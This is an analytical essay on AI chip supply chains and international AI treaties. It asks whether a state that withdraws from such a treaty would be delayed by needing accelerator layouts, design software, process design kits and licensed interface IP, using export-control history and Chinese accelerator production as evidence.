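# Whether chip designs, design software and licensed IP would limit an AI chip breakout

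## What a fab needs before it can make an AI chip

Large AI models train and run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The company that designs an accelerator usually doesn't make it. Nvidia owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI logic chips at around 90 percent. Because different companies usually design and make accelerators, a country can have a capable fab but no accelerator design to make in it.

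That possibility matters to people who want to limit AI by treaty. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a full treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power spent on training any one model, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and bans research that leads toward superintelligence. Chip production would continue, but it would be monitored from the fabrication of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator) through testing, packaging and assembly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already treated the fab as one of the places where inspectors could begin tracking a chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI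 Activities* (2025) suggests that inspections at a declared fab, meaning one that a state has reported to the inspectors, might enforce, for example, a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs.

### Leaving the agreement

If a state leaves the treaty and turns its declared fabs to making AI chips for itself, arms-control writers would call the move a breakout and the time it takes the breakout time. Scher and colleagues measure breakout time from a group's first attempt at superintelligence to its success, but for a fab the relevant period is shorter and ends when the state can make AI chips freely. Chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, whereas a fab goes on producing them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already shows some concern about this kind of breakout. Its governing council could cap yearly output of AI chips, allowing enough to replace ageing ones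 and expand a little, so that no member builds up spare capacity to use after leaving. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consensus, and the council would weigh the risk that the buyer later withdraws.

A few months of breakout time could matter a good deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers that holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The time a follower needs to catch up determines that window, which shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. The model doesn't include fabs, and its numbers depend on the assumed growth rate of computing power, but they suggest a scale for judging delays in chipmaking.

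The published proposals differ on how a state should leave. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the state to declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests and to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year under the Outer Space Treaty. Unusually, the state must also spend those 12 months handing over or permanently disabling, under the council's supervision, its large chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), such as advanced chipmaking equipment. After it has left, the other members may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. The permitted actions range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes.

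Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of 4 months. This is meant to give members enough warning to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that was far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke chose 4 months because the fastest large AI data centre to date took about that long to build. The figure falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. The reasoning is sensible for this case, but it doesn't address how much notice would cover a state that still has to make its chips.

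If a departing state honoured the terms Scher and colleagues propose, it would have no advanced fab left and could not break out by this route. The scenario therefore needs a state that gives notice but keeps its machines, or a treaty that requires little more than notice. Both are plausible. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, a case Scher and colleagues raise themselves.

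Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft restricts the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips, so a compliant state should leave with no better accelerator than it had on joining. But a chip design is a set of files, and the exit article mentions clusters and equipment. Inspectors could watch a state dismantle a lithography machine, but would find it much harder to confirm that it had kept no copy of a file. Design work is also harder to detect than factory work. Scher and colleagues think members could extend monitoring to individual chip designers if they accepted the expense, and suggest monitoring the companies as a cheaper option. If some design work goes undetected, a state can do it before or during the notice period, and the months spent on it add nothing to the delay after the state leaves.

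What a declared fab needs also depends heavily on what it was making. A fab that produced authorised accelerators has everything in place to produce more of them. One that produced smartphone processors may run a suitable process (a foundry's particular recipe for making chips, often labelled by a node such as 7 nm), since some processes serve both kinds of chip, as Scher and colleagues point out. But it would lack an accelerator design to make with that process.

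### From architecture to masks

Engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software for nearly every step of producing an accelerator design, including checking it and preparing it for manufacture. The whole process commonly takes more than a year for a new accelerator.

Chip design begins with architecture. Architects start with the workload, a power budget and a limit on the chip's area, and use performance models, sometimes written in a modelling language such as SystemC, to produce a specification. For instance, an architect might choose a grid of 256 by 256 units that each perform one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At a clock rate of 1 GHz, that gives 65,536 × 10⁹, or about 6.6 × 10¹³, multiply-add operations a second, provided that data reaches the grid fast enough to keep it busy. Much of the architect's effort goes into supplying data at that rate.

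Engineers then write the specification as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. RTL defines what each of the chip's registers (small stores that hold a value between clock ticks) will contain after the next tick, given what all of them contain now. It describes the chip's behaviour but not its physical form. Designers rarely write all the RTL themselves. *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that they save time by using IP blocks, which are ready-made circuits from other companies. These blocks come either as RTL, known as soft IP, or as a finished layout, known as hard IP, which is a geometric drawing of every layer of the circuit and suits only one manufacturing process.

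Verification runs alongside. A simulator takes the RTL and a set of testbenches, programs that feed the design signals and compare its responses with the right ones, and produces a list of failures. *InCoder-32B* (2026), a paper on a language model for industrial programming, rebuilt this part of the flow from public tools, with Icarus Verilog and Verilator as simulators and Yosys for the synthesis step that follows. So the early stages do not strictly depend on a commercial vendor, at least for designs of modest size. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes chip-design courses at five European universities that also load designs onto reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) before manufacture, because a block can pass its own simulation and the whole chip can still fail to start up or communicate with its peripherals. A fault that gets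 past every check shows up in the first silicon, and fixing it requires a respin, a corrected design with new masks.

Logic synthesis then turns the RTL into gates. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the synthesis tool first rewrites the logic in an intermediate form, such as a graph of only AND gates and inverters. The tool restructures this graph to shorten the longest chains of gates, since each gate delays the signal. It then maps the result onto the foundry's library of standard cells, which are small pre-drawn circuits that each perform a simple function. The output is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. From this step on, the design contains cells specific to a particular manufacturing process.

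Place-and-route software turns the netlist into a layout, and *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work into five steps:

- Floorplanning assigns regions of the chip to the large blocks and fixes where the pins go.
- Power planning lays down the grid of metal that carries current, with enough of it that the voltage doesn't sag and the wires don't degrade.
- Placement gives every cell a legal position, keeping wires short and avoiding congestion.
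- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal to all the registers at nearly the same moment.
- Routing draws the remaining wires through the metal layers, within the foundry's spacing rules.

Each step constrains the ones after it. A poor floorplan can leave too little space for the wires, and engineers then have to go back to an earlier step. *VeriLoC* reports that they often repeat placement and routing many times to get a good result.

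Sign-off is the last set of checks. The inputs are the layout, the netlist and the foundry's rule files, and the output is either a clean report or a list of violations. Design-rule checking looks for shapes that the fab cannot print reliably. Layout-versus-schematic checking confirms that the drawn circuit is the intended one, and equivalence checking that its logic still matches the RTL. Timing analysis covers every path from one register to the next. Leaving aside small differences in when the clock arrives, each path must satisfy

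launch delay + gate delays + wire delays + setup time ≤ clock period

where launch delay is the time a register needs to put out its value and setup time is how long the next register needs that value to hold steady. At 1 GHz the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds, and a single path that takes 1,010 can make the chip give wrong answers at full speed.

When the layout passes its checks, the design team sends the file to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The chip still needs a mask set, the plates that carry the layout's patterns into the lithography machines. An advanced process uses dozens of masks, because each layer needs at least one and the finest layers may need several. Before the masks are made, more software distorts the drawn shapes to compensate for the blurring caused by the light, so that the intended pattern prints on the wafer. That software relies on models of the fab's own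 equipment.

None of these steps is secret. At the Technical University of Denmark, one of the universities in the account by Pezzarossa and colleagues, twenty students took a 10 mm² chip through all of them in a spring 2026 course using open-source tools. The layout passed its design-rule, layout-versus-schematic and timing checks and was sent for manufacture in May. It used SkyWater's 130 nm process, which is decades old. Nvidia's H100 accelerator is 814 mm², has about 80 billion transistors and is made in TSMC's 5 nm family, and the course does not show that open tools could handle a chip like that. For the more advanced 22 nm chips in the same programme, the universities used commercial software. Pezzarossa and colleagues warn that when a course relies on commercial tools and processes, licences, non-disclosure agreements, restrictions on process files and export controls can limit who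 takes part. Commercial tools also generally need a valid licence key to run.

### Why a layout belongs to one process

The standard cells, spacing rules and timing data in these steps come from the process design kit (PDK), a package that the foundry writes for its customers. The PDK contains electrical models of the transistors and rule files for the sign-off checks. Together with its companion libraries, it also provides the standard cells, input and output circuits and memory blocks. Designers choose a PDK early, and every shape in the finished layout depends on it.

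A second foundry cannot simply print a layout designed for the first foundry's process. Its machines may not be able to print the narrowest lines. Even if they can, its transistors will switch at different speeds, its cells will have different heights and pin positions, and its metal layers will have different thicknesses and spacings. Two processes both called "7 nm" can differ in all these ways, because the label has not matched any dimension on the chip for a long time.

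RTL does not specify transistors or wires, so engineers can run the same RTL through synthesis with another foundry's library to get a new netlist, which they then place, route and check. Similarly, programmers can compile the same source code for many kinds of computer, though each compiled program runs on only one kind. The Danish students relied on this portability when they put six copies of PicoRV32, a free processor core published as RTL, onto their chip.

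Porting a chip design, which means reworking it so that a different process can make it, is somewhat harder than the comparison with software suggests. A compiled program usually still works on a slower computer, but a chip made on a slower process may not work. For example, a path that takes 950 picoseconds on the original process fits within the 1,000 picoseconds that a 1 GHz clock allows. If every element on the new process is 20 percent slower, the path takes 1,140 picoseconds. The designers can lower the clock to about 877 MHz and lose performance, or they can rewrite the RTL to split the work across two clock ticks and verify it again. Porting is therefore rarely automatic, even for the purely digital parts.

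The PDK for a withdrawing state's own fab is already in the country, and no foreign supplier can take it away. But a PDK has to work with the design software. Engineers write its rule files and models in the formats of particular tools, generally those that the foundry's customers use. If the state lost those tools and moved to others, engineers would have to prepare and test the files again.

### The parts of an accelerator

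An accelerator's designers don't produce all of it in the same way. Four parts matter most.

The compute array is digital logic that repeats one small multiply-add unit thousands of times in a grid, and it goes through the flow from RTL described above. Companies usually design it in-house, because the array and the software that keeps it busy distinguish their products.

On-chip memory holds the numbers that the array is about to use. It is mainly SRAM, a fast memory whose cells are among the most tightly packed shapes on the chip. The foundry normally develops the basic cell along with its process, and the foundry or an IP company supplies a memory compiler, a program that generates memory blocks in the sizes a designer requests. The accelerator company decides how much memory to include and where to put it, but seldom draws the cells itself.

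The HBM interface connects the chip to its stacks of memory. It consists of a controller, which is digital and can come as RTL, and a PHY, the circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals at the chip's edge. Many companies license the PHY as hard IP from specialist suppliers.

Chip-to-chip links let thousands of accelerators work on one model. They rely on circuits called SerDes, which turn wide, slow streams of data into narrow, very fast ones and back. Chip designers commonly license these circuits too, although the largest, including Nvidia, design their own.

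The PHY and the SerDes are hard for a state to move to another fab. They are largely analogue circuits, which work with continuous voltages, and no synthesis tool can regenerate them from RTL for a new process. Specialists design them around the measured behaviour of one foundry's transistors and then test them in silicon. So a state may be able to move an accelerator's RTL fairly easily but would still have to get new versions of the PHY and SerDes from somewhere else. These circuits are closely tied to the features that make a chip useful for AI. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplying units, and those units sit idle if the accelerator cannot reach its memory.

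Besides the fab, a withdrawing state needs a design, the EDA tools to finish or change it, and IP blocks that suit its own process, though it may not need all of them on the day it leaves. A state with a verified accelerator layout for its own process can go straight to masks, because the design work is finished and the layout already includes the IP blocks. A state with only the RTL, or a layout drawn for a foreign foundry, needs working tools and a PHY and SerDes for its own process before it can tape out. A state with neither RTL nor a layout has to start from the architecture. Design readiness therefore means having a verified layout for the state's own process or being able to produce one quickly.

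## Three views on whether design readiness would slow a withdrawing state

No state has yet joined an AI treaty, let alone left one, so opinions about design readiness come from two related debates. Analysts of US export controls have argued for years about how much losing American design software hurts China's chip industry. Writers on AI agreements have thought a great deal about fabs and much less about chip design. Some of these people see design tools and IP as a choke point, some think any cutoff would leak too much to stop a determined state, and some assume that a state would run short of manufacturing capacity before design became a limit.

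### Design tools as a choke point

Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of the world's EDA software. Synopsys and Cadence also license many of the interface blocks that accelerators need, so a single US order could stop both kinds of supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which draws on work by the OECD, explains that a country can't quickly write its own tools because the tools, the libraries, the engineers' skills and the specifications of the manufacturing process have to pass their tests as a set. Even after a foundry has rewritten its rule files for a new routing program, few designers will trust the program's timing estimates until some chips have come back from the fab and run at the predicted speed.

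Design tools also have to keep up with the foundry. Richardson and Aarne lay out this argument in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, before disputing the conclusion people usually draw from it. They estimate, roughly and from Chinese writers' accounts, that foundries revise their PDKs about once a month on average. According to those writers, each update checks the customer's software licence, and the foundry generally supports only the latest version. A designer's cracked copy therefore stops matching the foundry's current PDK, and the mismatch shows up at verification. Tools for advanced processes change more often, so they take more work to keep cracking. Richardson and Aarne think that pirates without corporate backing can get no further than 28 nm, though they allow that a company with Huawei's resources might.

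Stewart Randall, who heads the electronics practice at the consultancy Intralink, made the industry's case in TechNode (2025). He put the three vendors' share of EDA sales in China at around 80 percent, down from over 90 percent in 2019 but still above their global share of about 70 percent. China had at least 60 domestic EDA companies, more than the rest of the world combined, and they covered nearly every category of tool. But the products that had passed customer trials were mainly for analogue circuits or older processes. Empyrean and Primarius, two leading Chinese vendors, might claim to support 7 nm or even 5 nm, but only for part of the design flow. Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Cambricon's Siyuan, among the most celebrated Chinese AI chips, still depended on imported tools.

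Randall thinks the gap persists because EDA software improves as customers find bugs and vendors fix them, so a tool that few companies use stays full of bugs. He wrote that having no imported tools would be "a catastrophe for Chinese chips".

US officials have acted on similar beliefs. They cut off ZTE and then Huawei in 2018 and 2019, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, whom Richardson and Aarne cite, says those measures worked so well that they inspired the controls of 2022. In May 2025 the Trump administration extended the restrictions to the whole of China, targeting what The Wire China described as a major choke point, but the ban lasted little more than a month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* recommends "weaponizing" EDA and says policy debates overlook it. By contrast,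 CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, lists control of EDA software for China's fabs only after controls on chipmaking equipment and materials.

In a breakout, the delay would come from the time it takes to design a chip. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, repeats the usual industry figures of 18 to 36 months, well over $400 million and a team of hundreds for a new leading-edge chip. A state that left with no accelerator design and then lost its tools would presumably need longer. Even 18 months is longer than the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and more than four times the notice that Finke recommends.

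AI agents may shorten the work. *Academia x Industry* (2026) cautions that EDA tools could hold them back, because a company can freely add agents but has a limited number of software licences, and each run of the tools takes a long time. Fast approximate models can replace some of those runs early in a project, but preparing a design for fabrication still requires full sign-off runs.

### How a cutoff leaks

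Huawei produced 7 nm chips in 2023 despite being under restrictions since 2019, and Richardson and Aarne assume that its engineers used controlled American software. They consider three explanations for how Huawei got access. It could have hacked the software, as the chip company InnoGrit once did with Synopsys licence keys, but they find this the least likely because Huawei sells abroad and vendors could sue it there. It could have relied on a contract signed before the controls took effect. Their sources disagree on whether such contracts run one year or three, and one passed on a rumour that Huawei had signed a multi-year deal just before the 2022 controls. They favour the third explanation, that Chinese buyers used shell companies and other intermediaries. Regulators can take years to shut down a shell company that a buyer can set up within days.

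The rules also had gaps. The August 2022 controls covered software for gate-all-around transistors, a newer type in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Vendors complained that they couldn't tell whether the controls covered tools that handled both new and old types. They could remove the newer capability and keep selling the rest. Processes at 7 nm and 5 nm use the older type, so the controls would have had little effect on an accelerator designed for those processes.

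The evidence for any one route is thin. The multi-year contract is a rumour, and the best-documented scheme that Richardson and Aarne describe, Huawei's attempt to share licences through a joint project with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, failed. They make a good case that several routes were open to a company in Huawei's position, but it's less clear that a withdrawing state could rely on them. The US bureau that enforces these export controls had a small budget and databases that crashed routinely, but a coalition that had just lost a member over superintelligence would probably try harder to enforce them.

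They also argue that experts may be crediting software restrictions with damage that hardware controls caused. When they wrote, before the 2025 ban, every US control on design software had come with controls on hardware. The 2019 measures against Huawei, for example, also cut it off from TSMC. This seems right to me for the early cases, and it weakens Randall's prediction too, since he groups EDA with equipment and materials when he says that China could make no advanced chips without imports. Their own example of damage from hardware controls is less convincing. They say that SMIC, China's largest foundry, gave up its 14 nm process within a year for lack of American equipment, which is hard to reconcile with the 7 nm chips that SMIC was making for Huawei in 2023.

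Randall notes that during the 2025 ban Chinese customers could keep using tools they had already licensed, and would lose maintenance and updates only when their contracts ended. Meanwhile, Chinese vendors gained what they had most lacked, customers with no alternative. An Empyrean director announced that the company aimed to join the top tier of suppliers, and The Wire China reports that the short ban benefited Chinese developers. If that pattern holds, each cutoff makes the next one less effective, so a treaty coalition that hoped to use one after a withdrawal would do better if there had not already been several.

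Vendors could close some of these gaps by running the software on their own cloud servers, which would let them end access on the day a state withdrew. Richardson and Aarne report that all three vendors offered cloud versions but had not moved over completely. An industry expert told them that cloud delivery alone wouldn't stop customers who use false identities and intermediaries.

### Manufacturing as the tighter limit

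People who write AI treaties mostly leave out chip design, and seldom argue that it is unimportant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements by purpose. Eleven of their categories concern keeping new chips under control. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, six would track chips through production, three would inspect fabs and two would restrict exports of fab equipment. None of the eleven categories covers design software or IP. The categories are broad, so a proposal could mention design without the categories showing it. Scher and Thiergart, for example, suggest that inspectors evaluate chip designs, but the purpose is to confirm that the chips contain the agreed monitoring features.

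Concentrating on factories makes sense because very few suppliers make the equipment and parts behind advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, three make HBM, and TSMC dominates both advanced logic and the packaging that joins it to memory. With so few sites, treaty members could, in the worst case, halt all new production. The treaty notes on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, name the same bottlenecks and mention Nvidia's dominance of chip design only to show how narrow the supply chain is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar approach in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a US–China deal. The two governments would tell chip companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors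 and inspectors.

Two analyses of the chip industry give this view some support. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would make millions of chips one year and run short of HBM the next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise examines how good China's chips are and how many it can make, given that US controls keep Chinese firms out of overseas fabs. But Huawei has had accelerator designs for years, so its shortages were likely to be in something other than design. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about a state whose fabs have made only phone processors.

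No paper on AI agreements appears to have estimated how long the design step of a breakout would take. The closest figures measure other things. Scher and colleagues say that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary AI infrastructure, but they assume the world has decommissioned its AI chips and their supply chain. Finke's notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. The AI Futures Project estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert if it began a year before a deal. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the range as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant total. This estimate covers chips that have already been designed and made.

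Leaving design out makes sense if the worry is a secret project inside the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs can't produce frontier AI chips today, so a state cheating in secret would be stuck long before it needed a layout. But if a state withdraws with its declared fabs intact, the inspections, caps and tracking end, and its output then depends on how many wafers it can run, how many of the chips work and how much HBM it can find. Those may well limit volume more tightly than design does, but the state can't make any chips without a layout.

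### Harm to an industry and delay to a state

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing harm to a commercial chip industry with delay to a state that will accept worse chips and doesn't care about licences. People often treat evidence that losing design software harms the industry as if it showed that the state would be delayed.

A commercial designer is tied to current, licensed tools. It competes on speed, power and cost, often on the newest process, and sells in countries where an EDA vendor can sue it. If it uses TSMC, it also deals with a foundry that cares whether its software is legitimate. A withdrawing state is under much less pressure to use such tools. Its own fab has no reason to reject a design because a licence check failed. The state also controls the PDK, so it could freeze a version that works with its installed tools and give up later process improvements. If engineers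 could defeat the licence check, that would also ease the licence shortage that *Academia x Industry* describes, although the long running times would remain.

The catastrophe in Randall's article would follow if Chinese firms had no imported tools at all, but the ban he was writing about left the installed ones in place. He also expects China to find workarounds, as it did when it lost access to advanced equipment, though he says they are wasteful and never produce the best or cheapest chips. Those drawbacks would worry a company's shareholders, but a government that had just left a treaty in order to build superintelligence would probably pay the extra cost.

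A state that accepts worse chips has to make more of them to get the same computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. At that ratio, a state needs about 167,000 Ascends to match 100,000 H100s, before counting any losses from linking more chips together. Each chip uses wafer area, packaging capacity and HBM. Settling for a weaker design therefore shifts some of the difficulty from design to manufacturing, where the treaty drafters expected it to be.

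Ignoring licences has limits too. If nobody has ever designed a PHY for the state's own process, there is nothing to steal.

Some delays can matter even if the state is indifferent to commercial standards. A company can absorb a three-month slip in a two-year project, but the response window in *Agreements Have a Clock* is at most a year, so three months is a large part of it. A cutoff too weak to do lasting damage to an industry could still give the remaining members useful time to respond.

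### The questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to seven questions, most of which have some evidence behind them:

- Does the state already hold a finished accelerator layout for its own process? If it does, a software cutoff delays nothing until it wants a better chip.
- How long does it take to port a design from another foundry's process? The choke-point argument needs this to be slow, since many states could plausibly get hold of somebody's RTL.
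- Can the state get an HBM PHY and SerDes that work on its process? This could hold it up even if everything else about the port went well.
- How long would a new accelerator take with good tools? The 18 to 36 months in *Design Conductor* describes leading-edge commercial products, and a plainer chip might need less.
- For how long do installed tools keep working once the vendor stops supporting them? Richardson and Aarne's scepticism depends partly on the answer being years.
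- How good are domestic tools at the node the state's fabs run? Randall's verdict on China dates from 2025, and he expected a ban to speed the tools up.
- Could the state steal or secretly buy what it lacks before it leaves? Anything it obtains during the treaty or the notice period comes off the delay afterwards.

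## Chip designs a state would already hold

China already makes AI accelerators in its own fabs. If it left an agreement while those fabs were still intact, it could keep making the same chips. Few other states are in that position. A finished design also becomes somewhat less useful the longer it is stored.

### Accelerators from Chinese fabs in 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best documented, but several rivals also design accelerators:

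- The Ascend 950PR is meant mainly for running trained models. SMIC makes it on a process called N+3, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes as a 7 nm-class node that does without EUV lithography. Huawei sent samples to customers in January and reportedly aimed to make about 750,000 of the chips in 2026. That number is a target, and nobody outside Huawei has published a count.
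- The Ascend 950DT is the training version, presumably on the same process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026), Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of linked 950DTs, can join up to 8,192 of them to reach 8 exaflops with 8-bit numbers (FP8), or about 1 petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) per chip. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000.
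- The Ascend 910C is the previous generation. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of linked 910Cs, a claim that City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) repeats. A full-size one holds 384 chips, so 1,000 of those would mean 384,000 chips. Some may contain dies that TSMC made before Huawei moved the design to SMIC.
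- Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon come next in a ranking by the market research firm IDC, which Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* cites. IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* adds Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Suiyuan as emerging competitors. Reliable figures for these companies' processes, performance and output are scarce.

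There is better evidence that Huawei's chips exist than of how many there are. In September Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use, but the system it had shown in July contained 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the advertised maximum. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the start of commercial service in China, so customers could only just have begun renting the chips.

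The figures for the rest of the market are worse. IDC put Nvidia's share in China at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia's share fell to zero. IDC and Huang may be counting different things. Market share is also a poor guide to where a chip is made. According to Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera*, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance still depend, to varying degrees, on foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung. A Chinese company could therefore sell many accelerators without having a layout that SMIC could use.

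Doubts about volume hardly matter for design readiness. One accelerator in steady production at SMIC is enough to show that China has a layout that works there, and the 950PR appears to be in steady production. Huawei also admitted in September that it could not make enough chips for domestic demand, which is a shortage of manufacturing rather than designs.

### What "ready" means

Before production wafers can start, the fab needs a layout that has passed sign-off against the fab's design rules and, ideally, has already produced working chips. It also needs a mask set, which a mask shop typically takes weeks to make. Without EUV machines, the fab has to print the densest layers in several passes, each with its own mask, so the set is larger and takes longer to make. If the fab has kept the masks from an earlier production run, it doesn't need to have new ones made.

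The remaining work can overlap with manufacturing, since an advanced wafer usually spends a few months in the fab. Engineers need a test program, the sequence of signals that a testing machine sends to each die to find the faulty ones. Packaging untested dies would waste scarce HBM on broken processors. Testing is especially important at SMIC, which gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does. Engineers also need a package design, which sets out how the processor, memory stacks and power supply connect.

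Finally, the chip needs software. A compiler translates an AI model into instructions for the chip, and libraries supply fast versions of common operations such as matrix multiplication. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei has an equivalent, CANN, and its engineers reportedly worked directly with DeepSeek before the release of the V4 model in April 2026. Alibaba and Tencent had V4 running on their cloud services within hours of its release, but this took close cooperation between a chip company and a model developer.

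Training on Huawei's chips is further behind. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mostly to run them. The Ascend 950 also has a new architecture, and Tom's Hardware suggests that adoption may be slow partly because software has to be redesigned for it. Huawei expects Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT in 2027. A state that left a treaty to build superintelligence would care most about training, so it might have finished chips for some time before it could use them well, though this wouldn't delay the first wafers.

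### Fabs in one country, designers in another

Taiwan has few well-known accelerator companies, but customers send TSMC their finished layouts at tape-out, and TSMC normally keeps the masks at its fabs. Taiwan therefore physically holds the layouts and masks needed to make most of the world's best accelerators, even though Nvidia, Google and others own the designs. If its government were willing to ignore that ownership, it could start production without doing any design work. Copies of Nvidia's software already run in data centres worldwide.

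A state could have advanced fabs that have never made accelerators. Intel makes processors in Ireland on an advanced process, for example, but it doesn't make Nvidia's GPUs there. Ireland is unlikely to break out of a treaty, but a withdrawing government with fabs like these would have no accelerator layout to run on them.

The United States has the strongest chip designers, but they have drawn most of their layouts for TSMC's processes. TSMC's Arizona fab could use some of these directly, while Intel's American fabs would need new layouts made from the same RTL. In China, Huawei has layouts for SMIC's processes, but a company that relies on Samsung or TSMC would have to rework its chip design before a domestic fab could make it.

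### What a state could keep inside an agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets members keep making replacement chips, which makes design less likely to slow a breakout. To make replacements, a fab needs a current accelerator layout, working masks and engineers who know the product. A state that left the treaty while making authorised chips would keep all of these and could raise output as far as its machines and HBM supply allowed.

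If an agreement stopped accelerator production altogether, a state's companies would still have archives of layouts from before the agreement. They could lawfully keep these, because the draft restricts the design of better chips but does not require anyone to erase old designs. Masks might also remain in storage, unless the agreement specifically required their destruction.

An agreement may also permit chips that are similar in design to the ones it forbids. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Huawei's announced plans for the Ascend 960 show how small the difference from a training chip might be. The 960PR and the 960DT both have a listed speed of 2 petaflops in FP8 and a 2.2 terabyte-per-second interconnect. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, and the 960PR has 192 GB at 2.4. If the two share a processor die, as these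 figures suggest but do not prove, a state could make the 960PR for years under an agreement and then switch to the 960DT mainly by changing the memory and the package.

An authorised chip might also contain a monitoring circuit that a withdrawing state would want to remove. Engineers can sometimes disable a circuit by rerouting a few wires, which means replacing only the masks for some of the metal layers. They would need working design tools and another round of sign-off, but far less time than for a new chip. A well-protected chip, however, might not run without the circuit.

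Masks are physical objects, so inspectors could look for them. A lithography machine normally exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so a mask for an 814 mm² chip such as the H100 holds one copy of the design, while a mask for a 100 mm² phone processor can hold about eight. An inspector might be able to tell the two apart without learning any trade secrets. This method would work less well for accelerators made from several smaller dies.

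Layout files are much harder to control than masks or machines. The layout of a large chip fits on a few hard drives, and the designer, the foundry, the mask shop and their backup services may all have copies. An inspector who finds and deletes one copy still doesn't know how many others there are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and easy to monitor. That advantage doesn't extend to copies of a file.

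They are more hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews, which they think could test claims about chip production. These methods seem more promising for detecting new design work than for finding stored designs. A secret accelerator design project would involve a large team, any of whom might talk. Keeping an old layout might involve two system administrators, neither of whom would need to know what the files are for.

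### How a stored design ages

A stored layout can become outdated as the fab changes. Richardson and Aarne roughly estimated that foundries revise their PDKs about once a month, so a design stored for two years might be about two dozen revisions behind. Many of those changes would be harmless, and foundries routinely make old products for years. But if the fab has replaced machines or altered the recipe since it last made the chip, transistors may switch at slightly different speeds, and the corrections for light blurring drawn into the masks may no longer suit the equipment. Engineers would have to run sign-off again with the new files and fix whatever failed, so losing design software would start to matter at that point.

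Masks also deteriorate. Residues can slowly form a haze on the surface under intense ultraviolet light, so a fab has to inspect and clean old masks before using them on expensive wafers.

Memory changes faster than most of the layout. An accelerator's HBM interface works with particular generations of memory, and HBM4 doubles the number of data connections per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. A chip built for HBM3 cannot use the new stacks, and manufacturers will eventually stop making the old ones. This may be less of a problem for China than for other states. Lupa.cz reports that CXMT, China's main domestic supplier, is one or two generations behind in HBM, which would keep older memory in production for longer. A state could also store compatible stacks with the design, though inspectors would be more likely to find the stacks than the design.

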